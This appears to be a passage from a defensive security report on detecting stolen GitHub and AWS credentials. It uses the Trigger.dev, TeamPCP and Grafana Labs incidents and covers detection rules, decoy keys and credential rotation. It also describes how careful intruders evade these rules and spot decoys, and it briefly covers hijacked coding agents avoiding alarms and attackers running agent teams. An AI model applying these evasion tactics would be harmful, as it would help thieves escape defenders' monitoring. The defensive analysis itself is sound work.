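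The location rule would have fired when the requests moved from the US to India, 29 minutes after the last wave from the US. It might have fired at the first clone if the engineer had used GitHub from Germany in the hour before, but Trigger.dev published no log entries for that hour. The rule needs only the country, which GitHub records by default. It can also fire on legitimate activity, because people use VPNs and a cloud development machine in an American data center would make a German developer appear in two countries every day.

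The working-hours rule ties for first place in the table but is the weakest of the three that fired. The first clone came at 23:36 German time, and the engineer had been installing packages at 21:27 that evening, so a rule this strict would go off on many ordinary nights. Starting the quiet period at midnight would delay the alarm until the fourth wave, after about 230 clones. Starting it at one in the morning would delay the alarm until 02:56 UTC, more than four hours after the first clone. The rule would be more useful for raising the priority of another alarm than for waking someone up.

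The fourth rule would have failed, as in many of the Nx cases, because the repositories were apparently in the engineer's personal account. Trigger.dev found three with random names and three more labeled "Sha1-Hulud: The Second Coming". They were empty by then, but the worm normally uses such repositories to store stolen credentials. Trigger.dev doesn't say when they were created. Since the worm usually uploads what it finds automatically, they may have appeared soon after the infection and before the first clone, which would make them the earliest signal. The engineer's security log and GitHub's public event feed would have shown them, though GitHub warns that the feed can be delayed by 30 seconds to six hours.

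An earlier alarm could have prevented only some of the damage. The first wave took about three minutes, less time than most people need to read an alert and find the right settings page. If the later waves mostly copied the same repositories, much of the company's private code had been copied by 22:40. A person responding at 23:00 could still have prevented the force-pushes and cut the intruder's access by 16 hours. Protecting the code itself would have required automatic account suspension, which is reasonable after 20 clones in a minute but not when somebody is only working late.

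### What a patient intruder could avoid

An intruder who expects these four rules can avoid them all. Cloning five repositories a day would not trigger the clone rule, and copying all 73 would take about two weeks. Connecting through a rented server in Germany would avoid the location rule, at least if the defender compares only countries. The intruder could also work only during German office hours. At Trigger.dev, the fetches on the second morning fell within those hours, and only the location rule would have caught them. The fourth rule is the easiest to avoid, because the intruder can send stolen data to their own server instead of to GitHub.

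A rule that tracks clones over a longer period would help. It could count how many private repositories an account has cloned for the first time in the past month, since a developer usually works on a small and fairly stable set. GitHub keeps clone records for only a week, so a company would need to stream the log or export it regularly to run this rule.

The short retention also helps intruders who wait. ilert's *Posthog* summarizes the post-mortem by PostHog, an analytics company whose packages helped start the worm's spread. According to the summary, someone stole a bot's GitHub token on November 18, and its next known use was on November 23. PostHog discovered the attack the following morning, about 30 hours before GitHub would have deleted any Git events from the day of the theft. If the intruder had waited two more days, those events would have been gone by the time PostHog discovered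 the attack.

### The background traffic

Thresholds also have to allow for strangers who constantly probe companies' GitHub organizations. Datadog's *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) describes several overlapping campaigns that used GitHub's API to list organizations, their repositories and their members. From October 2025, Datadog confirmed more than 50 "ghost" accounts taking part. These accounts were two to five years old and had been left unused, which made them look more trustworthy than new ones. Each was typically active across many organizations for one to three weeks, then stopped.

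Most of the requests were for public information, so they succeeded and looked like normal traffic. GitHub supplies no location for events on resources outside the organization, so a location-based rule would not work here. An alarm on every unfamiliar account would be useless because any popular open-source project attracts thousands of such accounts.

Between late December 2025 and early January 2026, another campaign used tokens stolen from real GitHub users. Within a few minutes, dozens of accounts sent requests to a single organization, trying to read commits in its private repositories, but failed. A rule that counts actions per account could still have missed them, because with so many accounts, each needs to make only a few requests. The requests had similar user agents, the names that programs give when they contact a server. Each was GitHub-Commit-Fetcher or GitHub-Event-Fetcher,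 followed by a version number that rose as the campaign went on.

Datadog rarely saw confirmed access to private code. In one case, a program called repo-dumper got into a private repository, and the audit log recorded both clones and API requests. Datadog already knew the two accounts involved from earlier failed attempts.

Datadog therefore recommends focusing on requests that succeed, reach a private repository and use an access token. This filter removes most of the background traffic but would probably have kept the clones of Trigger.dev's private repositories. Datadog's searches cover API requests and zip downloads as well as clones, so they would also catch an intruder who copies code without using Git. But they leave out clones made with SSH keys, which are also common, and Trigger.dev does not say which credential the intruder used. The repo-dumper case is also a reason to keep a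 list of accounts that have tried and failed, even if they don't trigger an alert.

User agents are a good way to find careless intruders, but they are less reliable against careful ones, who can choose any name, including that of the ordinary Git program. Datadog also notes that companies increasingly run small internal tools, some written by AI, with names much like the suspicious ones. Defenders need a list of their company's own tools to judge whether an unfamiliar name is suspicious.

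### What limited the damage

Branch protection, a setting that stops people from overwriting a chosen branch, rejected four of the intruder's force-pushes at Trigger.dev, including two to the company's infrastructure repository. The setting also matters because an intruder who can push to a main branch may be able to change its workflows. Trigger.dev had protected only some of its main branches, and has since turned the setting on for every repository with meaningful code.

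The worm also did not spread through Trigger.dev's packages, because the engineer had no npm publishing token on the laptop and the company required a second login factor to publish. Otherwise, the infection might have reached everyone who installed Trigger.dev's software.

The company has since turned off installation scripts and now refuses packages less than three days old. The age limit alone would probably have prevented this compromise, because the malicious packages had been public for only about 16 hours when the engineer installed one. However, it depends on somebody else discovering the malware within those three days.

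Removing the engineer from the GitHub organization was a quick and effective first step because it cut off access to private repositories without anyone having to identify the stolen token. It did not secure the engineer's personal account, which the intruder had also used to star hundreds of unrelated repositories.

GitHub has since added more precise tools. *Enterprise-wide credential management tools for incident response* (2026) introduced a temporary block on single sign-on for everyone except the enterprise's owners, and a way to withdraw all token and key authorizations at once. *Self service credential revocation for incident response* (2026) made it possible to do this for one user. In August, *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) extended the tools to individual organizations and single types of credential. An employer can delete tokens only if it manages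 the employee's GitHub account. If the account is personal, the employer can only withdraw the tokens' authorization for its own organizations, and the employee has to delete the tokens.

Cutting off access to the cloud accounts took longer. The team removed the engineer from its secrets manager at about 15:40 and from Amazon's staff sign-in service at about 15:45. But existing Amazon sessions still worked, and Trigger.dev found that it could not revoke them. At 16:35, an hour after first seeing the attack, the team added a policy that denied requests from those sessions. A stolen session could therefore still have worked for about 50 minutes after the staff list showed the engineer's Amazon access as closed.

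Amazon's log showed only read requests from the engineer's account, and the engineer confirmed making them. But Amazon also warned Trigger.dev about calls to list and read secrets, typical of the worm, in a test account that nobody had used for months. The company deleted that account. Its statement that nobody accessed its Amazon resources therefore seems reliable for the main accounts but less certain for the test account.

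### Restoring 199 branches

GitHub probably still had the overwritten commits, but no branch contained them anymore, so the team needed to find their identifiers. Trigger.dev got most of these from GitHub's event feed, which records every push, including the intruder's force-pushes, with the commit that the branch pointed to before it. The team wrote a script that looked up the latest push to each branch and read the identifier of the commit before it.

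Forks of the public repositories still had the original commits and served as a check. The developers' laptops also had the commits, along with Git's local record of where each branch had pointed. By 22:35, seven hours after the attack, the team had restored all 199 branches.

The same script could give a wrong answer in an attack where the intruder pushes to a branch twice. The latest event would then lead back only to the intruder's first commit, so the investigator would have to find the first malicious push instead.

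Push events also disappear from the feed sooner than Trigger.dev's account suggests. The account says GitHub keeps them for 90 days, but GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024) had announced a reduction to 30 days from January 30, 2025. The feed also returns at most 300 events, according to GitHub, and a busy repository can produce that many in far less than a month. A team planning to use this method should save the feed on the first day, before its own repairs add new events.

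Trigger.dev also overstates the effect of a force-push when it writes that one erases the history from GitHub's servers. Since 2023, each GitHub repository has had an activity page that anyone with read access can open. The page lists force-pushes with the user who authenticated (GitHub, *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*) and lets users compare a branch before and after one (GitHub, *View repository pushes on the new activity view*, 2023). For a few damaged branches, this is simpler than a script, and it supplies the branch-level detail that the audit log's push entries lack.

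### A private key in the trash

The most serious discovery came a day later, at 18:51 on November 26, when the engineer was going through files recovered from the laptop and found a private key in the trash folder. The key belonged to Trigger.dev's GitHub App, an integration that customers install on their own repositories. GitHub downloads such a key automatically when someone creates it. The engineer had deleted the file but not emptied the trash, so TruffleHog could have read it.

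The app had permission to read and change customers' code, open pull requests and start deployments. Trigger.dev put a new key into production at 20:16, less than an hour and a half after the discovery but almost 48 hours after the infection. It had removed the engineer from every service the day before, but this did not affect the old key because the key identified the app rather than a person.

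Trigger.dev found no sign that anyone had used the key. The company argues that an attacker would also have needed each customer's installation number, which was in a database the intruder never reached. But it concedes that somebody with the key could in theory have asked GitHub for a list of all installations, so keeping the numbers secret offers little protection. The company also reports that the notifications GitHub sends to the app showed no suspicious pushes or pull requests. This is good evidence that nobody changed customers' code through the app, but it doesn't show whether anybody read the code, since reading produces no such notification.

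Trigger.dev asked GitHub for further access logs and emailed customers instructions for checking their own. A customer checking whether its repositories had been cloned would have had to act quickly, because the log entries from the night of the infection would expire on December 1 or 2. Customers without Enterprise Cloud might not have been able to read those entries.

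## Stolen cloud keys in the cloud logs (TeamPCP, March 2026)

At Trigger.dev, nearly all the evidence was in GitHub's log and little was in Amazon's. Thieves who go after cloud accounts leave more evidence in the cloud logs. In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP put credential-stealing malware into four tools that developers use. The first was the security scanner Trivy, on March 19. By March 27, the group had also added malware to KICS (another scanner), LiteLLM (a library for calling AI models) and a Python package from the communications company Telnyx. The malware collected cloud keys, SSH keys, Kubernetes settings and build secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers.

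Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* describes what happened to the secrets after they were stolen, based on its incident responders' work on multiple attacks. It covers the campaign as a whole and gives no dwell time for any single company. The first use of the keys came so soon after the theft that Wiz suspects TeamPCP used them itself, but it can't rule out that other groups had them too.

Much of the evidence comes from CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log. An entry normally records the name of the call, the time, the key or role that made it, the sender's network address and the user agent. A developer or coding agent might make almost any of the calls in this case during normal work, so an investigator learns more from the other fields than from the call's name.

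### Testing the keys and listing what they open

An attacker with thousands of stolen keys first needs to find out which ones work. Within hours of the first infected Trivy release, Wiz saw somebody testing keys with TruffleHog, the tool that had searched the laptop at Trigger.dev. TruffleHog tests an Amazon key by calling `GetCallerIdentity`, which returns the key's account and user. The call requires no permissions, so it works with any valid key. Some companies plant decoy keys that raise an alarm when someone uses them to make this call.

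Developers make the call to check which account they are logged in to. Many deployment scripts start with it, and a coding agent may make it before doing anything else in the cloud. A company's own security team may also run TruffleHog to find leaked keys.

The call is suspicious when it doesn't match the key's normal use. For example, the earliest testing address on Wiz's list belonged to the mobile carrier Vodacom, and a key used only by build jobs shouldn't appear on a phone network. TruffleHog's name in the user agent field is enough to justify an alarm if the company doesn't use the tool. A call made with a key that has been unused for months is also a good sign of theft, although an occasional yearly job could explain it. It also helps to check whether the same address tested several of the company's keys within minutes, since a developer rarely holds other people's keys.

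As little as 24 hours after the theft, the intruders began using the working keys to list users, roles, servers, databases, domain names, storage buckets and the names of stored secrets. CloudTrail records these requests under names such as `ListUsers`, `DescribeInstances` and `ListSecrets`. The intruders were especially interested in ECS, Amazon's service for running containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run.

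The attackers moved faster on GitHub. One address that Wiz links only to copying data from GitHub was active by 00:57 UTC on March 20, about six hours after the first recorded key test.

Listing is also common in ordinary work. Opening a few pages of Amazon's web console produces a burst of listing calls, and inventory tools may list everything in an account every night. A coding agent asked to find out why a deployment failed might list clusters, databases and servers in under a minute. Speed used to suggest a script, but it is a weaker sign in a company where agents do this work.

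The range of calls is more informative. Someone repairing a container has no obvious reason to list domain names and user accounts. It is best to compare the calls with the key's own history. If a build key has been used for a year to upload files to one bucket and is then used to list all users, the owner should be able to explain why. Amazon will refuse many of these requests if the key has narrow permissions, and CloudTrail records refusals too. A run of refusals from different services suggests a user who doesn't know what the key is for, although an agent exploring an unfamiliar account can leave the same pattern.

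### Reading secrets and running commands

The intruders then took data from storage buckets, databases and Secrets Manager, Amazon's service for storing passwords and keys. Each secret they read produced a `GetSecretValue` log entry. Wiz recommends looking for many such entries from one cloud key in a short time.

Counting every secret read would cause false alarms, because applications often read their secrets when they start. Restarting 200 containers could produce hundreds of log entries in a minute, most of them for the same few secrets, so counting different secrets works better. The order of the calls also helps. An application normally has the name of its secret in its settings, so it doesn't need `ListSecrets`, but an intruder who doesn't know the names has to request the list first. Somebody moving the company to a new password store, or an agent searching for an old password, may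 also request the list and then read most of the secrets on it. Both are rare enough that a defender can ask about each case.

The logs contain less detail about the other two sources of data. Reads of stored files appear as `GetObject` entries if that optional logging was on. CloudTrail doesn't record queries run inside a database, so an investigator needs the database's own logs.

The intruders used ECS Exec, a feature that opens a command line inside a running container, to run Bash commands and Python scripts, explore the environment and take data. CloudTrail records an `ExecuteCommand` entry that identifies the key used to open the session. The commands typed in the session are available only if the company's settings send its output to a log.

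Developers use the same feature to debug programs that fail only in production, and they may let an agent do it. Its use is more suspicious when the key belongs to a build system or opens sessions in several unrelated applications. Security software inside the container can also show which process started a command, which for this feature is Amazon's SSM agent. Wiz also detects programs that were not in the container's original image, the template it started from, but a developer who installs a debugging tool would trigger that detection too.

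Commands that an intruder runs inside a container can often use the container's own role, so later CloudTrail entries may show that role and the company's network address instead of the stolen key and the intruder's address. To keep track of the intruder, an investigator needs to list every container accessed with the key and examine how each container's role was used afterwards.

### Deleted workflow logs

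The intruders also used stolen personal access tokens to open GitHub pull requests containing malicious workflows. The workflows ran in the victim's repository and could probably read its contents and any secrets available to the job. In some cases, Wiz found traces of Nord Stream, the secret-extracting tool that UNC6426 used after the Nx attack. The intruders deleted the workflow logs after the runs finished.

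Deleting a workflow's log makes it harder to tell which secrets the job read, because the log shows the output of each step. But GitHub's audit log records the deletion, and such deletions are fairly unusual. GitHub removes workflow logs automatically after a set period, so most teams seldom need to delete them. A developer might still delete a log because a job printed a password in it, or run a script that clears out old ones.

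Timing usually distinguishes routine log cleanup from an intruder hiding their activity. A cleanup script deletes many logs at once, most of them weeks old. An intruder deletes the log of a job that has just run, often from a workflow that nobody had seen before. Someone who has just leaked a password into a log will also delete the log quickly, but they can say which password it was and should already have replaced it.

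GitHub keeps its records of clones for only a week, so a company that investigates a month later may still find the deletion entry but no record of the copying. The pull request normally stays visible too, and its commits include the workflow file, which shows which secrets the job asked for. The company should rotate all of them, even if no log proves that the job succeeded.

### Combining three weak signals

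A rule that tracks each key over several days can combine these events into an alert that justifies waking someone at night, which none of them would alone. The table describes such a rule for a company with 1,000 keys. The thresholds and false alarm counts are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Signal for a single key | Innocent cause | Keys affected in a normal week |
|---|---|---|
| First use from a new network, or first use in 90 days | Travel, a VPN, a new build service | 50 |
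| Listing calls to at least five services that the key has not used in 90 days | A new tool or agent | 20 |
| A request for the list of secrets, then reads of at least ten different ones within an hour | A migration or backup | 5 |

With 1,000 keys, separate alarms for the three signals would go off about 75 times a week. If the signals were independent, the probability of all three affecting the same key in a given week would be 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.005, or five in a million. An alarm that required all three would then go off falsely about once every four years.

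They are not independent, though, because an engineer who sets up a new tool may connect from a new network, list everything and read a dozen secrets on the same afternoon. If one in five of the 50 keys on a new network also lists many services, and one in ten of those also reads many secrets, the rule produces one false alarm a week, 200 times as many as the simple multiplication gives. A security team can still check one alarm a week properly, but probably not 75.

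To catch TeamPCP, the rule has to link signals up to several days apart. The tests began within hours and the listing about a day later, so a rule that required all three signals within one hour would miss the intrusion. The rule also has to group events by key rather than by IP address. Of the eleven addresses that Wiz published, five were used only to test keys, and just one was used both to test keys and to explore Amazon accounts. Grouping by address would therefore usually have split one intrusion into two harmless-looking pieces.

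By the time the third signal appears, the intruder has read at least ten secrets. A company could therefore message the key's owner after two signals and disable the key automatically after three. Amazon lets customers deactivate a key without deleting it, so disabling the wrong key might stop releases for an hour but would be easy to undo.

A coding agent on a developer's laptop can produce the second and third signals, but it normally connects from the developer's usual network, so the rule usually won't flag it, whether or not it has been hijacked. The hijacked agent in Mitiga's interview case would avoid the alarm for this reason. An agent on a provider's servers may cause a false alarm by producing all three signals while doing what the developer asked. Giving agents their own cloud role would help with both problems, because the rule could then compare an agent with its own past behavior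 and the company could deny it access to most secrets.

### What Amazon's own detector adds

GuardDuty, the threat detection service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, can make some of these comparisons for customers. According to AWS, it issues a finding called `CredentialAccess:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior` for unusual calls that fetch passwords or secrets, including `GetSecretValue`. The finding can cover one call or several related calls by the same user. A similar finding covers unusual listing calls. In an example finding from AWS, the caller's network was unusual for that user and for everyone else in the account, and the user did not normally list database tables or look up database snapshots. That finding combines versions of the first two signals in the table.

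AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* gives the credential finding medium severity. That is reasonable for one odd call, but a team that responds at night only to high-severity findings wouldn't see an overnight finding until morning. GuardDuty can also combine several stages of an attack into one finding, using what LogForge's *AWS GuardDuty* calls proprietary correlation algorithms. Customers can't see or adjust these algorithms, so a simple rule of their own is still worth having.

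The credential finding uses CloudTrail's management events, which include reads of secrets but not reads of individual stored files. GuardDuty also examines network traffic and domain lookups, but it doesn't read GitHub's audit log, so it would miss the mass cloning and the deleted workflow logs even if both led directly to the Amazon intrusion. Because GuardDuty looks for unusual behavior, it has little to compare against when a key is new or when a different agent uses the key for a different task every day.

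The three-signal rule can also miss intruders who want computing power rather than data, because they may never read a secret. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) mentions an attacker who used an exposed GitHub token in April to start costly AI processors at a victim's expense. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes an optional feature that covers part of this problem. It flags suspicious use of Bedrock and SageMaker, Amazon's AI services, and names the identity that called the model. Rented processors that run outside those services would need a separate alarm, such as one on spending.

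### How long the indicators last

Wiz published the times when it first and last saw most of the addresses in its indicators, so we can estimate how quickly the indicators go out of date. Six of the ten addresses with both times were active for less than 13 hours, one of them for only 20 minutes. The longest any address was active was less than six days. The other lifetimes in this table are rougher estimates.

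| Indicator | Probable useful life | What makes it expire |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Days | The attacker connects through another server |
| Exact version of Amazon's Python library | Weeks | The attacker updates the library |
| Nord Stream's default branch name, `dev_remote_ea5Eu/test/v1` | Months | The attacker changes a setting |
| TruffleHog's user agent | Months or longer | The attacker changes the name it sends |
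| Use of VPNs and rented servers | Months, with gaps | The attacker connects from a large cloud provider |
| Testing, listing, then bulk reading | Years | The attacker already knows what the key opens, or works very slowly |

Expired indicators are still useful for searching old logs. A company that learns in June that it installed the infected Trivy release can search its March logs for the attackers' IP addresses from that month. Those addresses would be a poor basis for live alerts in June, because at least four of them belonged to the VPN service Mullvad, whose other customers may have used them before and since.

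Client versions vary more in quality as indicators. One of the user agents came from Amazon's Python library running on Kali Linux, a system made for penetration testers. The version number will soon be out of date, but the word "kali" will remain suspicious in any company that doesn't employ such testers. Git 2.43.0, which Wiz lists and notes is more than two years old, was a weak indicator from the start because it comes with Ubuntu 24.04, a very common Linux system.

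Attackers reuse tools, so tools stay useful for detection longer than addresses do. TruffleHog and Nord Stream had already appeared in the 2025 cases. TeamPCP also made little effort to hide. Wiz found resources that TeamPCP had named "pawn" and "massive-exfil", which a more careful group could rename in seconds.

Detection rules based on the type of network are already less reliable than they were in March. Most of the activity that Wiz saw came from Mullvad and from server rental companies such as InterServer, though somebody also tested keys with TruffleHog from one Amazon address for half an hour on March 27. MITRE ATT&CK's *TeamPCP (G1056)*, citing reports from May and July, says the group has also leased Google infrastructure for its attacks. Many companies have legitimate traffic from Google's network, so they can't simply block it.

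The sequence stays useful for detection longest because a thief with a large collection of unfamiliar keys has to find out which ones work and what they open. An intruder can shorten the process if the malware also collected configuration files that name the valuable secrets. An intruder who spreads the steps over a month would evade a rule that looks back only seven days, but the owner might rotate the key during that month.

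### An intrusion that took less than six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on September 8, describes a case that tests these rules. A suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organization's cloud account in the second quarter of the year. The attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a team of agents that scanned for vulnerable systems and collected credentials. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the campaign obtained thousands of third-party credentials and took less than six hours to plan, build and run. The agents fixed errors and changed network addresses without human help.

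The traffic came from the victim's own cloud, so to the rest of the internet it looked like an ordinary company's traffic. This may make it harder to distinguish from normal activity, CyberInsider notes, but how much harder depends on who is observing it.

A defender whose systems the agents scanned could no longer rely on lists of VPNs and rental companies. The three-signal rule would have been less affected if the attacker had later used a stolen key from the same place as the scans, because the rule compares a key with its own history. A key that had always been used from one office would still have appeared on a new network. But Wiz suggests comparing the organizations that own the networks, which fails if the key's owner and the hijacked company use the same cloud provider, because both would appear under the provider's name. A company can avoid this by recording the specific addresses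 its own servers use and treating the rest of the provider's network as unfamiliar.

The hijacked company was in a worse position, because the network signal would have been absent if the agents used its own credentials from its own servers. The company could drop that signal and rely on the other two. With the invented numbers above, it would then get at most five false alarms a week, because only five keys a week produce the third signal. It would also have had evidence that nobody else had, because its own servers were scanning strangers' systems. GuardDuty can report port scans, but the published accounts don't identify the cloud provider or what led investigators to the case.

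Automatically rotating IP addresses defeats blocklists, but it can help a defender who tracks each key's activity. Few legitimate users make calls with the same key from ten addresses in an hour, apart from build systems that run on many machines.

The order of events probably holds up better. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers considered the agents' speed and independence new, but not the techniques. They also found a separate server, called Recon, whose dashboard organized and validated more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Even with agents' help, its operators still needed to test what they had stolen. The accounts of the six-hour case don't cover whether anyone tested or used the credentials from that campaign, so the case is only a partial test of the sequence.

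Timing is the larger problem. A rule that runs once a night would have found TeamPCP's first tests before much of the listing began, but it could easily have reported the faster attack only after it was over. A rule for attacks that fast has to run every few minutes and disable keys without waiting for an analyst. In September, Google had not seen attackers run an attack autonomously from start to finish. By October 30, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described recent, highly automated intrusions that used agent frameworks, so some future attacks will probably take less than six hours.

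Faster attacks also reduce how much temporary credentials protect. Amazon responded to TeamPCP by recommending temporary credentials over long-term keys in a statement to SecurityWeek (*TeamPCP Moves From OSS to AWS Environments*). In March, using them would have stopped much of the damage, because most expire in well under the 24 hours that passed between theft and listing. If an attacker needs less than six hours, a twelve-hour credential may offer no protection, though a one-hour credential still might.

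## Decoy credentials that worked and a token that was missed (Grafana Labs, 2025 and 2026)

A decoy key (or canary token) can raise an alarm after a single call, unlike the three-signal rule for stolen cloud keys. Grafana Labs, which makes widely used monitoring software, caught an intruder this way in April 2025. In May 2026, an intruder copied all of the company's repositories, and its security team found out from a ransom demand. Grafana Labs mentions no coding agent in either case, but both times the intruder stole secrets from build jobs, where many projects now run agents.

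### The alert of April 26, 2025

The attacker got in through a workflow with much the same flaw as the one at Nx, but hid the command in a branch name instead of a pull request title. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), published two days later, reports that the attacker made the job write its environment variables to an encrypted file, then deleted the fork used for the attack. The attacker used one of the stolen credentials to do the same to four more repositories. That notice describes the four as private, but the company's August account describes all five affected repositories as public.

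The attacker then ran TruffleHog to see which of the stolen secrets worked. One of them was an Amazon key that Grafana Labs had planted among its GitHub secrets, and testing it sent an alert to Slack. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), the August account, says that the alert revealed the entry point and that the team contained the intrusion within minutes. The company has not published the times of the theft and the alert, so the dwell time is unknown.

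Grafana Labs believes the attacker wanted to collect tokens quietly for later use. It cites the incident response company Mandiant, which puts the average time between theft and use at 11 days. Without the decoy, the first sign of trouble might not have come until May.

### How a decoy cloud key works

Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*, describe a system that works roughly like this:

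1. The defender creates a user in an Amazon account, forbids it every action and generates an access key for it.
2. The defender leaves the key where an intruder would look and records the location in a database.
3. An intruder finds the key and tries it. Amazon writes an entry in its log, even if it refuses the request.
4. A program searches new log entries for decoy keys. When it finds one, it looks up the location and sends an alert.

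A thief has to send Amazon a request to find out whether a key works. TruffleHog does this by calling `GetCallerIdentity`, which Amazon answers even when a policy explicitly forbids the call, because a refusal would contain the same information, according to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*. A decoy with no permissions therefore passes the test just as a real key would.

Amazon's logging can delay the alert by 2 to 30 minutes, according to *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* from Thinkst, the company whose decoys Grafana Labs uses.

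A few Amazon calls leave no entry in CloudTrail, so a careful thief could use one to test a key. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a backup check that uses a separate Amazon report of when each permanent key was last active and on which service. The report contains no network address, and Amazon produces a new one only every four hours. But if a key's use appears there and not in CloudTrail, the thief was probably trying to avoid detection.

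Temporary keys probably lack this backup, according to *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, a guide from Tracebit, another decoy vendor. But they last 36 hours at most, so an alert from one shows that the theft was recent. A thief who tests a permanent decoy today could have stolen it at any time since the defender planted it, perhaps two years ago.

### Why TruffleHog recognizes some decoys

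Grafana Labs had tried Thinkst's free decoys before it moved to the paid service, and the change mattered in April 2025. Every Amazon access key has an ID that encodes the number of the account that issued it, and anyone can decode that number without contacting Amazon. Thinkst issues its free keys from a small number of accounts, so anyone who knows those accounts can recognize the free decoys.

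Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, examined about 500 decoys in public code and traced them to roughly half a dozen accounts. TruffleHog now checks whether each key's account number matches one of those accounts. If it does, TruffleHog labels the key a decoy and doesn't test it (Ayrey, 2024, *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*).

The list deliberately leaves out the accounts behind Thinkst's paid decoys, so TruffleHog treated Grafana Labs' key as real and tested it. If the company had still been using free keys, TruffleHog would probably have recognized them as decoys without triggering an alert.

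Intruders can also spot decoys without a list. Tracebit notes that they can compare a key's account number with those in nearby keys and settings. A permanent key also stands out on a laptop where every other credential is temporary. Decoys from the company's own Amazon accounts are more convincing, but a mistake in their permissions could give an intruder real access.

### What the placement reveals

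Grafana Labs stores decoy secrets in GitHub at both the organization and repository levels. An organization-wide secret can be available to workflows in every repository, so a decoy there can detect a break-in at any of them. If it is the only decoy to raise an alarm, though, the team has to consider every repository with access to it. A repository's own secret is available only to that repository's workflows, so if somebody tests a decoy stored there, the team knows which repository to investigate first.

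This works only if each location has its own key. Grafana Labs also recommends giving the decoy a name that blends in, such as AWS_API_CREDS instead of CANARY_TOKEN_AWS. Tracebit suggests tying a decoy to one build job, which would narrow the search further.

The attacker's code must also be able to read the decoy. GitHub gives a job only the secrets its workflow references, so a decoy that no workflow references won't be among the environment variables an attacker copies.

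### Five days in May 2026

By August 2025, Grafana Labs had planted tens of thousands of decoy credentials. On May 11, 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm reached the company's build machines through TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and stole credentials. According to an update from Grafana Labs (2026), the company detected the malicious activity that day and quickly rotated many tokens, but it missed one. The times in this table come from Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

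| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| May 11, 19:21 | Malicious code runs on the build machines and leaks credentials | |
| May 14, 07:21 | The intruder makes a first commit as grafana-delivery-bot | 60 h |
| May 14, 13:28 | Copying of repositories begins | 6 h 7 min |
| May 15, 20:57 | Extortionists publish their demand | 31 h 29 min |
| May 16, 08:30 | The security team learns of the claim | 11 h 33 min |
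| May 16, 17:39 | The team confirms the compromise | 9 h 9 min |
| May 16, 21:10 | The team finishes suspending all GitHub applications | 3 h 31 min |
| May 17, 23:23 | The team confirms that it has dealt with the last potentially exposed credential | 26 h 13 min |

The security team learned of the intrusion 49 hours and 9 minutes after the first malicious commit and 43 hours after the copying began. The extortion demand had been public for more than 11 hours when the team became aware of it. *Grafana confirms GitHub token breach cybercrime group claims the attack* (Paganini, 2026) identifies the extortionists as a group called Coinbase Cartel, which had listed Grafana Labs on its leak site.

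Grafana Labs had its best chance to prevent the theft in the first 60 hours. It already knew about the worm, and replacing the bot's credential before the morning of May 14 would have made the stolen copy useless.

Without the demand, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The security company CrowdSec lost about 170 private repositories through a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub*, 2026). That leak also happened in May, but CrowdSec (2026) says it didn't know until somebody told it on September 16.

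Neither of Grafana Labs' accounts from 2026 mentions decoys or explains why no alert revealed the copying. The June review lists "additional alerting" among the improvements made since the attack.

One possible reason is that the intruder didn't need to test an Amazon key. They already had a working GitHub credential, and cloning a repository doesn't set off a decoy key stored in it. However, the intruder also ran malicious workflows that exposed secrets, which Grafana Labs later rotated. If its decoys were still among those secrets, the intruder may have taken some and never tried them.

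A decoy repository might have worked better here. Someone who copies all of a company's repositories will also copy a private one that nobody uses, and GitHub's audit log can record the clone. Backup jobs would clone it too, so the team would have to exclude them from the alert. The clone-counting rule from the Trigger.dev case might also have caught the copying, unless the bot routinely cloned many repositories.

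### Deciding which credentials leaked

Grafana Labs believed its first credential rotation was complete, but later discovered that the attack had compromised a workflow it had judged unaffected. Finding every exposed credential is also a detection problem, because the team has to work out from incomplete records where the malicious code ran and what it could read.

Grafana Labs has not explained how it misjudged the workflow. This invented example shows one way it could happen. A team searches its workflow files for the command that installs JavaScript packages:

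| Workflow | How it installs packages | Found by the search? | Credential it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Command in the workflow file | Yes | Test database password |
| Documentation | Command in the workflow file | Yes | Website key |
| Plugin builds | Command in the workflow file | Yes | Package publishing token |
| Releases | Shared script in another repository | No | Release bot's key |

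The team rotates three of the four credentials. The release bot's key still works, and it can write to every repository.

A more reliable inventory starts from the jobs that ran. GitHub (2021) announced that its audit log would record each prepared job and the list of secrets supplied to it. In the example, the release job's entry would include the bot's key even though the install command was in another repository. At the time, GitHub offered these entries only to Enterprise customers, and only through the API.

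Even this list can be incomplete, because GitHub can't list a password that a job fetched from a separate vault or a key that was already on the build machine. The code at Grafana Labs ran on self-hosted runners, build machines that a company operates itself. If such a machine keeps its files between jobs, malware from one job may read the next job's secrets, even if that job never installs the package.

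Missing a single credential can also be enough to let an attacker back in. If 100 credentials leaked and reviewers had a 99% chance of correctly identifying each one, they would have about a 37% chance of finding all 100 (0.99 to the power of 100, assuming their mistakes are independent). Rotating every credential the malicious code might have reached, and investigating afterwards, is therefore safer. Grafana Labs did this in the second incident. It suspended every GitHub application within four hours of confirming the compromise, though it took almost 30 hours to finish rotating credentials.

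Other companies have made the same mistake. Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* describes an intruder who used one access token and three service account credentials that the company had failed to rotate after a breach the month before at Okta, its login provider. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* reported that an unrevoked master key had led to the theft of GitHub tokens and a malicious release of the LiteLLM library.

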